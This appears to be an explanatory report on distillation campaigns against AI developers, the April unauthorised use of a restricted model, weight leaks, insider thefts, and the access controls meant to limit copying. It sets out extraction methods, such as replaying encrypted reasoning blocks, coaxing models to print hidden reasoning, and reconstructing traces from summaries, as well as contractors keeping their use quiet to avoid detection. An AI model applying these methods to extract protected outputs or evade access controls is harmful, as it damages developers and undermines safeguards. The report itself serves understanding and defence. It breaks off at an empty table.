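On September 30, OpenAI described its own case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The activity began at a low level on July 1. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. OpenAI then searched for related activity, found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and stopped the campaign by July 28.

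The operators wanted OpenAI's hidden reasoning, and one of their methods was the kind of replay Anthropic had described. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. Independent researchers found related weaknesses at about the same time, so a copier didn't need inside knowledge to find the weakness. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the researchers' attacks worked in early July on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and stopped working after they told the companies.

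At the peak, each user made only about four matching requests, so a per-account request limit would not have hindered this campaign. OpenAI found it by looking for similar requests across many users.

The volume was tiny compared with Alibaba's. The harm is hard to judge because OpenAI did not give a success rate, name the models targeted, or estimate how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

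The attribution is also partial. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot and could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence in OpenAI's post for the Moonshot attribution. When he asked for more, OpenAI declined for security reasons.

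Anthropic's report makes the attribution more believable because it describes Moonshot using the same kind of method against a different developer in the same months. But the two accounts are not fully independent. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been sharing information about copying through the Frontier Model Forum since April.

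### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

In late October the technology news site The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's output to train their latest models. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* names the models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017. DeepSeek launched its model on October 17, less than seven weeks after OpenAI announced that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cyber ability. If the report is right, copiers can turn a new model's answers into a product within weeks.

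The GPT-6 Astra case is the least documented of the cases. There are no figures for volume or number of accounts, and nobody has said which of Astra's abilities the companies wanted. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately comment. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that no one has published logs or training data to support the report, and that similar answers from two models would not prove copying.

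The explanation from The Information's sources is plausible, though. They said that Anthropic's tighter protection of Claude's reasoning had pushed the companies towards OpenAI, much as Fable's safeguards had pushed Zhipu towards other models. Even if the companies did copy Astra, its public version keeps the standard cyber safeguards, so they would not have had direct access to what Daybreak Red partners can request.

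### How far to trust the developers

Developers are well placed to count requests because their own servers record them. Anthropic has also shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, some of whom could notice if its account were badly wrong. It is harder to be sure who sent the requests, and harder still to establish from outside what the copying added to a student model.

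The developers also have an interest in describing the threat as serious. Cheap Chinese models compete with theirs, and Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. In Anthropic's view, the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends in significant part on copying, so it doesn't show that the controls have failed. That may be true, but a list of exchanges isn't enough to establish how much of the progress depends on copying.

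The accused companies have said little. Moonshot denied in July that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation. In April, the White House made a general accusation against mostly China-based actors, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

In an advisory on September 8, two days before Anthropic's second report, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's two reports. The sixth is StepFun, which the agencies say used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic abilities of its Step 4 model. The advisory leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic's reports name. It therefore doesn't simply repeat Anthropic's findings,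 although the agencies may have relied partly on what developers told them.

Some details of the agencies' account are doubtful. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025, and R1 dates from January 2025. DeepSeek could have used these two models for later versions of V3, but not in the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify, so using it was not obviously wrongful. These problems don't undermine the central accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every entry as established.

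The most important disagreement concerns Claude Fable 5. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from it to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had made a similar accusation on July 22 and said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between routes to avoid detection. But Anthropic's September report identifies who was responsible in only one Fable case, and it names Zhipu.

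Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 16, no more than six weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. A US export-control order interrupted access to Fable during that period. Fable 5 was probably released too late to affect K3's pretraining, but early enough to affect its fine-tuning. The government may have information that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish. The Insider also reports an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, in which a notable share of K3's answers identified the model as Claude. Training on Opus could explain that just as well as training on Fable.

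Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers were unconvinced. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some stressed K3's own technical innovations.

The agencies' only statement on the Chinese state's role was that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* calls this wording careful. An embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

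The best evidence from outside the American companies and government comes from Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed in November. Reuters found that distillation from American models had spread from university research into ordinary industrial use (full report in the Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In April 2025, for example, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material, then used it to train small Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how groups of AI agents should divide up programming work, so that a smaller model could learn to do the same.

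These researchers published their methods, so they almost certainly trained on American models' answers. But the papers describe modest projects with older OpenAI models. They don't confirm the fake accounts, the extraction of hidden reasoning or the volumes that Anthropic reported. They also don't show that Beijing directed anything, and the government documents encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

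Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The public evidence cannot settle the question, but it supports the narrower conclusion that several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, have trained models on American models' answers, and that at least some have made great efforts to get them.

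### How a partner's extraction would differ

Much of the evidence in these cases exists because the copiers had to hide. They used false names, shared payment methods and thousands of accounts, and the developers caught them partly by noticing that the accounts behaved alike. A partner works under its real name and one contract, perhaps with a single account, so the developer may have no group of accounts to compare.

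Attribution becomes easier because the developer knows which organisation holds the account, but a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen key could have sent the requests.

Moonshot's customers were doing real work, so their relayed requests would have looked normal if someone had read them one at a time, even though the proxy accounts were suspicious. A security firm that trained a model on its own records would also have normal-looking requests, but no suspicious accounts.

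Zhipu's failure with Fable is less reassuring than it seems, because the cyber safeguards that blocked Zhipu are the ones Anthropic relaxes for approved users of Mythos. A partner with the same set of challenges could say it was training staff or testing a product, and might get the solutions that Zhipu could not.

Copying by a partner might not count as a distillation campaign under Anthropic's definition, which describes illicit distillation as "industrial-scale" and covert. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines model extraction as the use of legitimate access to collect material for training another model, which would cover a partner that quietly trained on its records.

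Partners could also affect the public campaigns by fixing weaknesses more slowly. After OpenAI closed the route that let operators replay hidden reasoning, it still had to bring the partner-hosted versions of its models up to the same level of protection, according to Tom's Hardware. Until it does, a copier may be able to use a weakness on a partner's service that OpenAI has already fixed on its own.

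## When have restricted models or developers' secrets been stolen or leaked?

In April 2026, people outside Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks without permission. This is the only well-documented case of outsiders gaining access to a restricted frontier model. No theft of a frontier model's weights became public in 2026. The best-known leaks of weights date from 2023 and 2024, and at least one of them began with an approved customer. Google and OpenAI have also lost design files or internal discussions, and xAI says it has too. Such material doesn't include the model itself, but it can help a rival build one.

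### What the press reported about Mythos Preview

Before Mythos launched, a security lapse exposed a description of it in a publicly accessible database, which is how Fortune first learned of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The leak did not give anyone access to the model.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. They belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. An anonymous source gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to the extracts in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026).

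The group reportedly had both the credential and the address needed to use Mythos over an API. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work on behalf of another company, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. The group then guessed the address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models.

The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the contractor's credentials as well as guessing the model's address. Many headlines concentrated on the guess, which makes it sound as if anyone with the right address could have used Mythos. If the report is right, the more serious failure was that a credential issued for one job also worked on a model unrelated to that job.

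The group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group kept to such tasks so that Anthropic would not notice. A person familiar with the group described its motive as curiosity.

TechRadar says the group had accessed other unreleased Anthropic models, but Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* says only that it might have, and that this was unconfirmed.

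At the time, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no sign that the access reached beyond that vendor or affected Anthropic's core systems.

### The Mercor breach

Some of what the group knew about Anthropic's naming habits came from an earlier theft at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train and assess AI models. Tom's Hardware traces that theft to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets software send requests to many companies' models. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, and a second group, Lapsus$, used the compromise to get into Mercor, which it had chosen as a target.

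Thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including job candidates' profiles and personal information. Mercor also handles data for AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with it. Several class actions followed over the personal information.

The naming details were useless to the group without a working credential, but they saved it some searching, which may help explain how it found Mythos on launch day. Once many contractors have seen a naming scheme, it is hard to make secret again, unlike a stolen key, which a developer can change within minutes.

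### Anthropic's account in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* describes an April incident differently from the press. According to the report, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which pay people to rate and write training examples, exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work.

The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two of them. The model ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. According to The Next Web's summary of the findings, the contractors took no weights, reached no customer data and did not get into Anthropic's core networks. ai.rud.is adds that their requests went through the vendor's environment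 rather than the API that ordinary customers use.

| | Press reports, April 2026 | Anthropic's account, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | A contractor and other members of a Discord channel | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Way in | The contractor's access and a guessed location | An API key obtained through a flaw in a data collection platform |
| Duration | From April 7 until at least the Bloomberg report on April 21 | Several weeks in all, with Mythos Preview reachable for about two |
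| End | Group still had access when Bloomberg reported | Contained within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning of it |
| Use | Simple websites and other harmless tasks | Work outside the contractors' assignments |

These are very probably two descriptions of one incident, since both involve contractors, a vendor's environment and the same month. April 7 to April 21 is exactly two weeks, and if the route opened before Mythos existed, that would explain how the group could have tried other unreleased models first. Two separate incidents would be worse for Anthropic, because outsiders would have found two ways into its most restricted model within weeks of its launch.

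Both versions of the break-in could be true. A key gets a request accepted, and the name or address determines which model answers it, so the contractors could have needed both the flaw and the guess. Hackread also says the group exploited shared accounts and API keys, but at vendors with access for penetration testing. No other account describes the vendors that way. The *Risk Report* calls them data-labelling firms, and it is more reliable on this point because Anthropic knows whom it hires.

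The press reports and the summaries of the *Risk Report* are harder to reconcile on who used the model. In the press version, a contractor let in people who had no connection with Anthropic. The summaries mention only contractors. Perhaps several members of the Discord channel worked for vendors, or perhaps Anthropic could identify the owners of the accounts but not everyone who used them. The difference matters because a vendor can discipline its own staff and search their computers, but has no such power over outsiders.

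Timing may explain the ending. The group could have shown Bloomberg a working model shortly before Anthropic heard about it. Bloomberg's request for comment might even have been the outside tip, although that is a guess based on the dates.

Either way, the 90 minutes measures how fast Anthropic responded once it knew. Before that, people had used its most restricted model for about two weeks, with a key meant for other work, without Anthropic noticing. That delay is a poor result for a model whose safety depended on controlling access.

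### Whose access failed?

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely.

His point about numbers is sound in general, but it doesn't fit this case. The group got in through a vendor that helps Anthropic collect training data, and neither account blames a Glasswing partner. Anthropic had chosen the Glasswing companies carefully, but it had also left the model reachable from an environment that few people would have considered part of the programme, so counting only the approved partners would have underestimated the number of ways in.

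The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) similarly describes the group as having exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those at a vendor that held credentials. Writing about safeguards in general, thezvi says that when someone claims to have beaten a classifier, there is a good chance that they found a route where it wasn't running. The contractors did not need a jailbreak for biology requests because nothing blocked them.

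Lindner also told Fortune that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had, but he offered no evidence. The incident shows that a capable intelligence service could have used the same flaw. Such a service would have had good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public evidence is little help in judging whether one did.

### Did anyone collect training data?

No public evidence suggests that the contractors or the Discord group saved Mythos's answers to train another model. The reported uses were casual, and small websites would be poor training data for copying Mythos's distinctive abilities. Collecting enough answers to be useful would also have required hundreds of requests a day, which would have been risky for a group trying to avoid attention.

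Of the risks raised by the incident, thezvi is by far most worried about distillation. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low, but that judgment appears in the *Risk Report*'s section on biological weapons. A reviewer looking for dangerous biology could pass over thousands of ordinary coding answers without considering that someone might be collecting them for distillation.

The same logs would show how many requests the key had made, but Anthropic has not published that number. It would be the most useful fact about the case, because a few hundred requests would practically rule out a serious attempt at copying, while tens of thousands would need an explanation.

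Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, which is mildly reassuring. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026, found malicious activity only on the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The contractors used Mythos in April, within that period, so Anthropic evidently did not regard their use as malicious. Both statements depend on what Anthropic looked for and could see.

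### A stolen key at METR

Attackers later stole an API key from the evaluator METR and used up AI credits worth about $600,000, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). A subsequent campaign against METR failed to reach its internal data.

At Mythos Preview's launch price, $600,000 would buy 4.8 billion output tokens, 24 times the total in 10,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each. This comparison shows only the scale, since a thief can use only the models the key gives access to, and the money also has to cover input tokens. Thieves often want free computing or something to resell, and the amount spent doesn't show whether anyone kept the answers.

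Evaluators such as METR test models hard as part of their job, so heavy and unusual traffic from an evaluator's key looks less suspicious than it would from a bank's.

### The claim that Chinese resellers offered Mythos

In June 2026 a claim circulated that Chinese proxy resellers were offering access to a Mythos model, but the evidence is very weak. No published transcript, test result or named buyer shows that any reseller had Mythos, and its name in a reseller's price list proves little because customers cannot see which model is answering.

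The seller could have put the Mythos name on a cheaper model. Buyers may not notice the swap, just as Moonshot's customers did not notice that Claude was answering them. A reseller could also have sold Fable 5 as Mythos, since the two perform about equally well on most tasks.

Mythos access would have been valuable to Zhipu, which gave up on copying Fable's cyber ability that summer because of the safeguards. If working access had been easy to buy from Chinese resellers, Zhipu would probably have bought it. This argument is not conclusive, because a reseller with one stolen key might have sold access to only a few customers at high prices.

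A buyer could test an offer by asking the model to do authorised security work that Fable blocks, then comparing the quality of its answers with those from a genuine Mythos account. A single pass wouldn't prove the offer genuine, because another capable model with weak safeguards might also answer. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the claim is better treated as a rumour than as a second leak of Mythos.

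### LLaMA, 2023

Leaks of weights are easier to confirm, because anyone can download the file and run it. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

The link was a torrent, a form of file sharing in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then the models had spread too widely to recall. Meta did not publicly identify the leaker.

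LLaMA was only weakly restricted, because Meta was giving the complete file to many outside researchers and relying on every one of them to keep a promise not to share it. Within weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta lost control of LLaMA a few months before it chose to release a better successor, Llama 2, in July 2023. Anyone could download Llama 2, and its licence allowed most commercial use.

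### Miqu, 2024

The closest precedent for a leak through a partner involves Mistral, a French AI company. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models and that it used the same prompt format.

A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the connection on X. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The file was a quantised copy, in which someone had rounded the weights to make it smaller and easier to run. This usually reduces quality somewhat. Mensch said the copy was also watermarked.

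Mensch described miqu as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Mistral did not press for its removal, and Mensch left a good-humoured comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might consider giving credit.

The case has most of the elements that worry developers of restricted models. Mistral had chosen its customers, but an employee of one of them leaked the weights, with no sign that the employer had approved it. Once the file was public, anyone could copy it. The main difference from Glasswing and Daybreak is that the customer had a copy of the weights, while partners in those programmes receive only the model's answers. An employee of one of those partners could post transcripts, but readers would still have to train a model on them.

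Mistral also had little to lose. Miqu was no longer its best model, and the company was already publishing the weights of other models. Mensch could therefore joke about the leak, which a company that had lost the weights of a model like Mythos would not be able to do.

### No public theft of frontier weights in 2026

No comparable leak of a current, restricted frontier model has become public. Anthropic says nobody took weights in the April incident, and the distillation campaigns against American developers collected the models' answers rather than their weights.

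This is only moderate evidence that no such theft has happened. A spy who stole weights would gain most by using them quietly, while the leakers of LLaMA and miqu exposed the leaks by posting the files. A developer might also discover a theft and say nothing, as OpenAI did for more than a year after a smaller intrusion in 2023.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented theft by an insider was of technology for training models. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he moved confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

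The sources count the files differently. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the figure of more than 500, while the 2025 indictment put it above 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), they covered:

- detailed designs for Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and for systems built from graphics processors
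- software that lets thousands of chips work together to train and run large models
- a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines

The material Ding took was closer to plans for a system that builds models, and included no model itself. Ding seems to have seen it that way. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. A Zhisuan document stated that, with experience of Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

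Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's first upload. According to the original indictment, he converted the material into another format before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed a further upload in early December 2023, but Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched its network records and found the earlier uploads. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern had used Ding's badge to make it seem that he was in the office while he was in China.

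A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on August 20. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

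The other seven convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too light for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal Google's property. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

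In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to the former Google engineer Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

Ding's case shows that even a large company may not notice its own employees copying files. Google owned both the network he copied from and the cloud service he copied to. A partner with a small security team might do no better at protecting a folder of transcripts.

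### xAI's suit against a former engineer

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models. The company alleged that on July 25, a few days before he resigned, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system. Li had sold about $7 million of xAI stock and accepted a job at OpenAI.

The complaint described the files as trade secrets about technology that could save a rival billions of dollars in research. It did not publicly list them, so outsiders can't tell how useful they would have been. xAI says it found the copying on August 11 in a routine review of security logs. It says Li admitted at a meeting days later that he had taken files and tried to conceal it.

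If xAI's dates are right, it noticed the copying after 17 days, while Google took 19 months in its own case. Seventeen days was quick enough for xAI to go to court before Li could have used much of the material elsewhere, but it may be too slow to stop a copy from leaving a company, which can take minutes.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024. According to its sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

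In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about a hack but did not tell the public, because no customer or partner information had been stolen. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. Some employees worried that a state such as China could use similar weaknesses to steal more important technology.

A rival that reads researchers' conversations may learn which ideas worked and which failed, and so avoid expensive experiments, even without obtaining code or weights. Nobody has shown publicly that another developer used what the hacker took.

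### How long discovery took

The times below run from the first known copying, posting or misuse until the developer found out or publicly confirmed it. Only xAI says it caught the copying through routine monitoring.

| Case | Asset taken | Route | Time to discovery | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model and its answers | API key obtained by contractors, reportedly with a guessed location | About two weeks | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic |
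| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Unknown person posted them on 4chan | Almost at once, because the post was public | Users of the message board |
| Miqu, 2024 | Quantised weights of an older Mistral model | Employee of an early-access customer | A few days from posting to Mistral's confirmation | Users who noticed the resemblance |
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs and software for AI supercomputers | Employee's personal cloud account | About 19 months | Google, after learning of Ding's company |
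| xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Confidential files about its AI technology | Employee's personal storage | 17 days | xAI, from security logs |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details of internal technical discussions | Hacker in the messaging systems | Not public | Not public |

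## Which access controls limit what a partner can take?

Vetting, restricted credentials and usage limits can keep most outsiders out of a partner's account, but a dishonest partner passes these checks as easily as an honest one. The developer can limit what the partner itself takes mainly by choosing which outputs to return. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made their models' hidden reasoning much harder to extract. Developers can't withhold the final answers, because partners join the programmes to get them.

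### Vetting the organisation and its users

Vetting keeps out applicants with an obvious reason to copy the model and gives the developer a known organisation to hold responsible. It becomes less reliable over time, since staff change jobs and companies change owners. A short list of users helps because the partner can realistically check each person and remove those who leave.

The strictest vetting on record applies to Claude Gov, a version of Claude that refuses fewer national-security requests. According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, every user must hold at least a Secret clearance and work on an accredited network. Few commercial security teams could meet those conditions. At the time, Anthropic did not monitor how these customers used the model, so protection against copying depended almost entirely on the government's checks.

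Vetting people also doesn't show whether their equipment is secure. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards and that a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's environment had connected them to the internet. Nobody copied a model, but the same kind of mistake could expose an evaluator's transcripts. Anthropic now sets security requirements for outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance.

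### Credentials that expire or work in only one place

To collect 10,000 transcripts from Mythos Preview in April, the contractors would have needed about 30 an hour. At that pace, a one-hour key that they couldn't renew would have got them only 30. A fast program could take far more in an hour, so short-lived keys work best with a rate limit.

Anthropic already applies such rules to its own staff. Staff using privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and only approved company devices can connect to systems that contain weights. Staff log in with physical security keys that work only on the genuine site, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. Sensitive systems also reject valid credentials from unapproved networks.

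OpenAI similarly restricts partners' use of GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses by default. This stops someone from using a stolen key from an unapproved address, but it doesn't stop an employee at their desk or an intruder already inside the partner's network. It might not have stopped the April contractors either, because their requests came through the vendor's environment, according to ai.rud.is.

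Expiring credentials are awkward for automated work. An overnight scan has to renew its credentials with nobody present, so the partner must store a secret that can request new ones, and a thief can steal that secret instead. Restricting access to approved network addresses is also awkward, because the addresses of cloud machines and travelling staff change, which tempts partners to approve wide ranges.

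### Limits on models, tasks and volume

A key can be limited to the models its holder needs. This would have been an easy way to prevent the April incident, because a key limited to the contractors' assigned models would have returned an error even when they guessed the address of Mythos.

Limits on tasks have a bigger drawback, because they block some legitimate work. Javaheri and colleagues think this trade-off is sensible within a single dangerous field, and cite the cyber safeguards that defeated Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable. Developers relax those safeguards for cyber partners, but the remaining limits, such as those on biology, still prevent these partners from copying all of the model's capabilities.

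Exemptions from safeguards also need careful record-keeping. When Anthropic switched off its biology classifiers for contractors, the same setting stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, which helped hide the mistake for eleven months.

Limits on volume slow a copier down, but a partner's normal use can produce enough output to train a copy. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers, according to KultureGeek, a French technology site. Someone who tries thousands of variations on an extraction request may therefore pay for blocked attempts too, as may a legitimate customer whose request the filter blocks by mistake.

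### Withholding probabilities and summarising reasoning

The developer can withhold the model's probabilities and return only the chosen tokens, though someone can still train a student model on those. Withholding the probabilities makes the known attacks on the last layer more expensive but doesn't rule them out. Carlini and colleagues described versions that need only the chosen token, but these take more queries and require an API that lets customers use logit bias. Most customers never look at the probabilities, though researchers use them to study how confident a model is.

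Hiding the full reasoning trace withholds more from a partner. Anthropic has shown summaries by default since Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI and Google also summarise their models' reasoning. But in the Oxford-led experiments, a weak model expanded summaries into approximate traces that were good enough to prepare a student model for reinforcement learning. The researchers also used this method on Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, but they couldn't compare the results with full traces because Google had already fixed the weakness that exposed them.

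Javaheri and colleagues argue that it is hard to withhold a model's reasoning from copiers without also withholding it from legitimate users. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs its steps, and so does someone collecting proofs to train a model. If the developer leaves steps out, the mathematician gets a worse product and may switch to a competitor. Partners are less likely to switch from a restricted model, because those that need one have few alternatives. A developer could therefore show partners less reasoning than it shows the public, although partners doing difficult security work may have more reason to check that reasoning.

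Even if summaries don't stop a determined copier, they can keep passwords and keys that appear in the model's reasoning from reaching the reader. They also force the copier to do extra processing, though Javaheri and colleagues found that this took little compute compared with reinforcement learning.

### Rewriting the text between tool calls

An AI agent repairing a program may read a file, run a test and then write a few sentences about what it found and what it will try next. Customers can see this text, and a student model can learn from it much as it would from hidden reasoning.

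Anthropic's defence is to have a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, paraphrase and shorten each passage of 50 to 500 tokens. The customer can still follow the work but loses some detail, which may matter when an engineer wants to know why something went wrong.

Anthropic tested two defences, summarising the reasoning and rewriting the connecting text, by fine-tuning base models, which have had only general pretraining, on transcripts from real use. The defences clearly reduced the models' gains on tests of agentic coding and cyber ability. Results in biology were mixed, possibly because useful biological knowledge is often in the final answer, which neither defence changes.

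Javaheri and colleagues list Anthropic's test among those that measured student models straight after fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning that can make up for learning from summaries. The result is therefore good evidence about a copier who can only fine-tune, but much weaker evidence about a rival AI company, which could also use reinforcement learning.

Anthropic called the protection "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it. A bug limited the rewriting in one product for a few days after Fable 5's launch. According to ai.rud.is, the protection covered only Fable 5 as of July. If so, Glasswing partners using Mythos 5 were receiving the connecting text in full, and their records would have been better training data than the public's.

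### Tying hidden reasoning to one conversation and one account

A model's hidden reasoning leaves the developer's servers in encrypted form. Tom's Hardware explains that the customer's software receives this encrypted block and returns it with the next request, so the developer doesn't have to store it. The customer can't read the block but the model can, so copiers tried to make a model print the contents, either by changing the conversation around the block or by giving the block to a weaker model.

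In response, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API checks any block of Claude's reasoning that a customer sends back. It rejects the request if the developer instructions, tools or messages before the block have changed since Claude produced it. Customers can choose to have the block removed instead, in which case Claude continues without that reasoning.

This check applies to every API account that uses Mythos 5.2 or Fable 5.2, including accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. On Opus 5.5 and several other models, it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw most distillation-related abuse from those accounts.

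On Mythos 5.2 and some other models, Claude can read a block of encrypted reasoning only if the request comes from the account that created it or a linked account. Someone who steals a partner's stored transcripts therefore gets the visible answers, but can't use an unlinked account to have Claude decode the reasoning. The rule is less useful against an insider, because Anthropic automatically links accounts within the same organisation, and it doesn't stop a thief who has the partner's own key.

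OpenAI has built similar protections into GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. If a customer changes an earlier message, its API discards the reasoning that followed, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning. OpenAI also trained the new models to refuse extraction requests and uses classifiers to check requests and answers.

The check causes problems for customers with complicated software. Their programs often shorten long conversations to save money, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through, and any of these changes can fail the check. Anthropic offers replacements for some of these functions, but partners have to adapt their programs to use them. If partners let the API drop the blocks instead, Claude may use many more output tokens, presumably because it has to repeat earlier reasoning.

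### How much have these protections reduced extraction?

OpenAI had six attacker models try to recover hidden reasoning from its models. The attackers could adapt to responses but had no inside access. OKDIARIO and IT之家 describe two versions of the test, one aimed at reasoning from an earlier request and the other at that from the current one.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
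|---|---|---|
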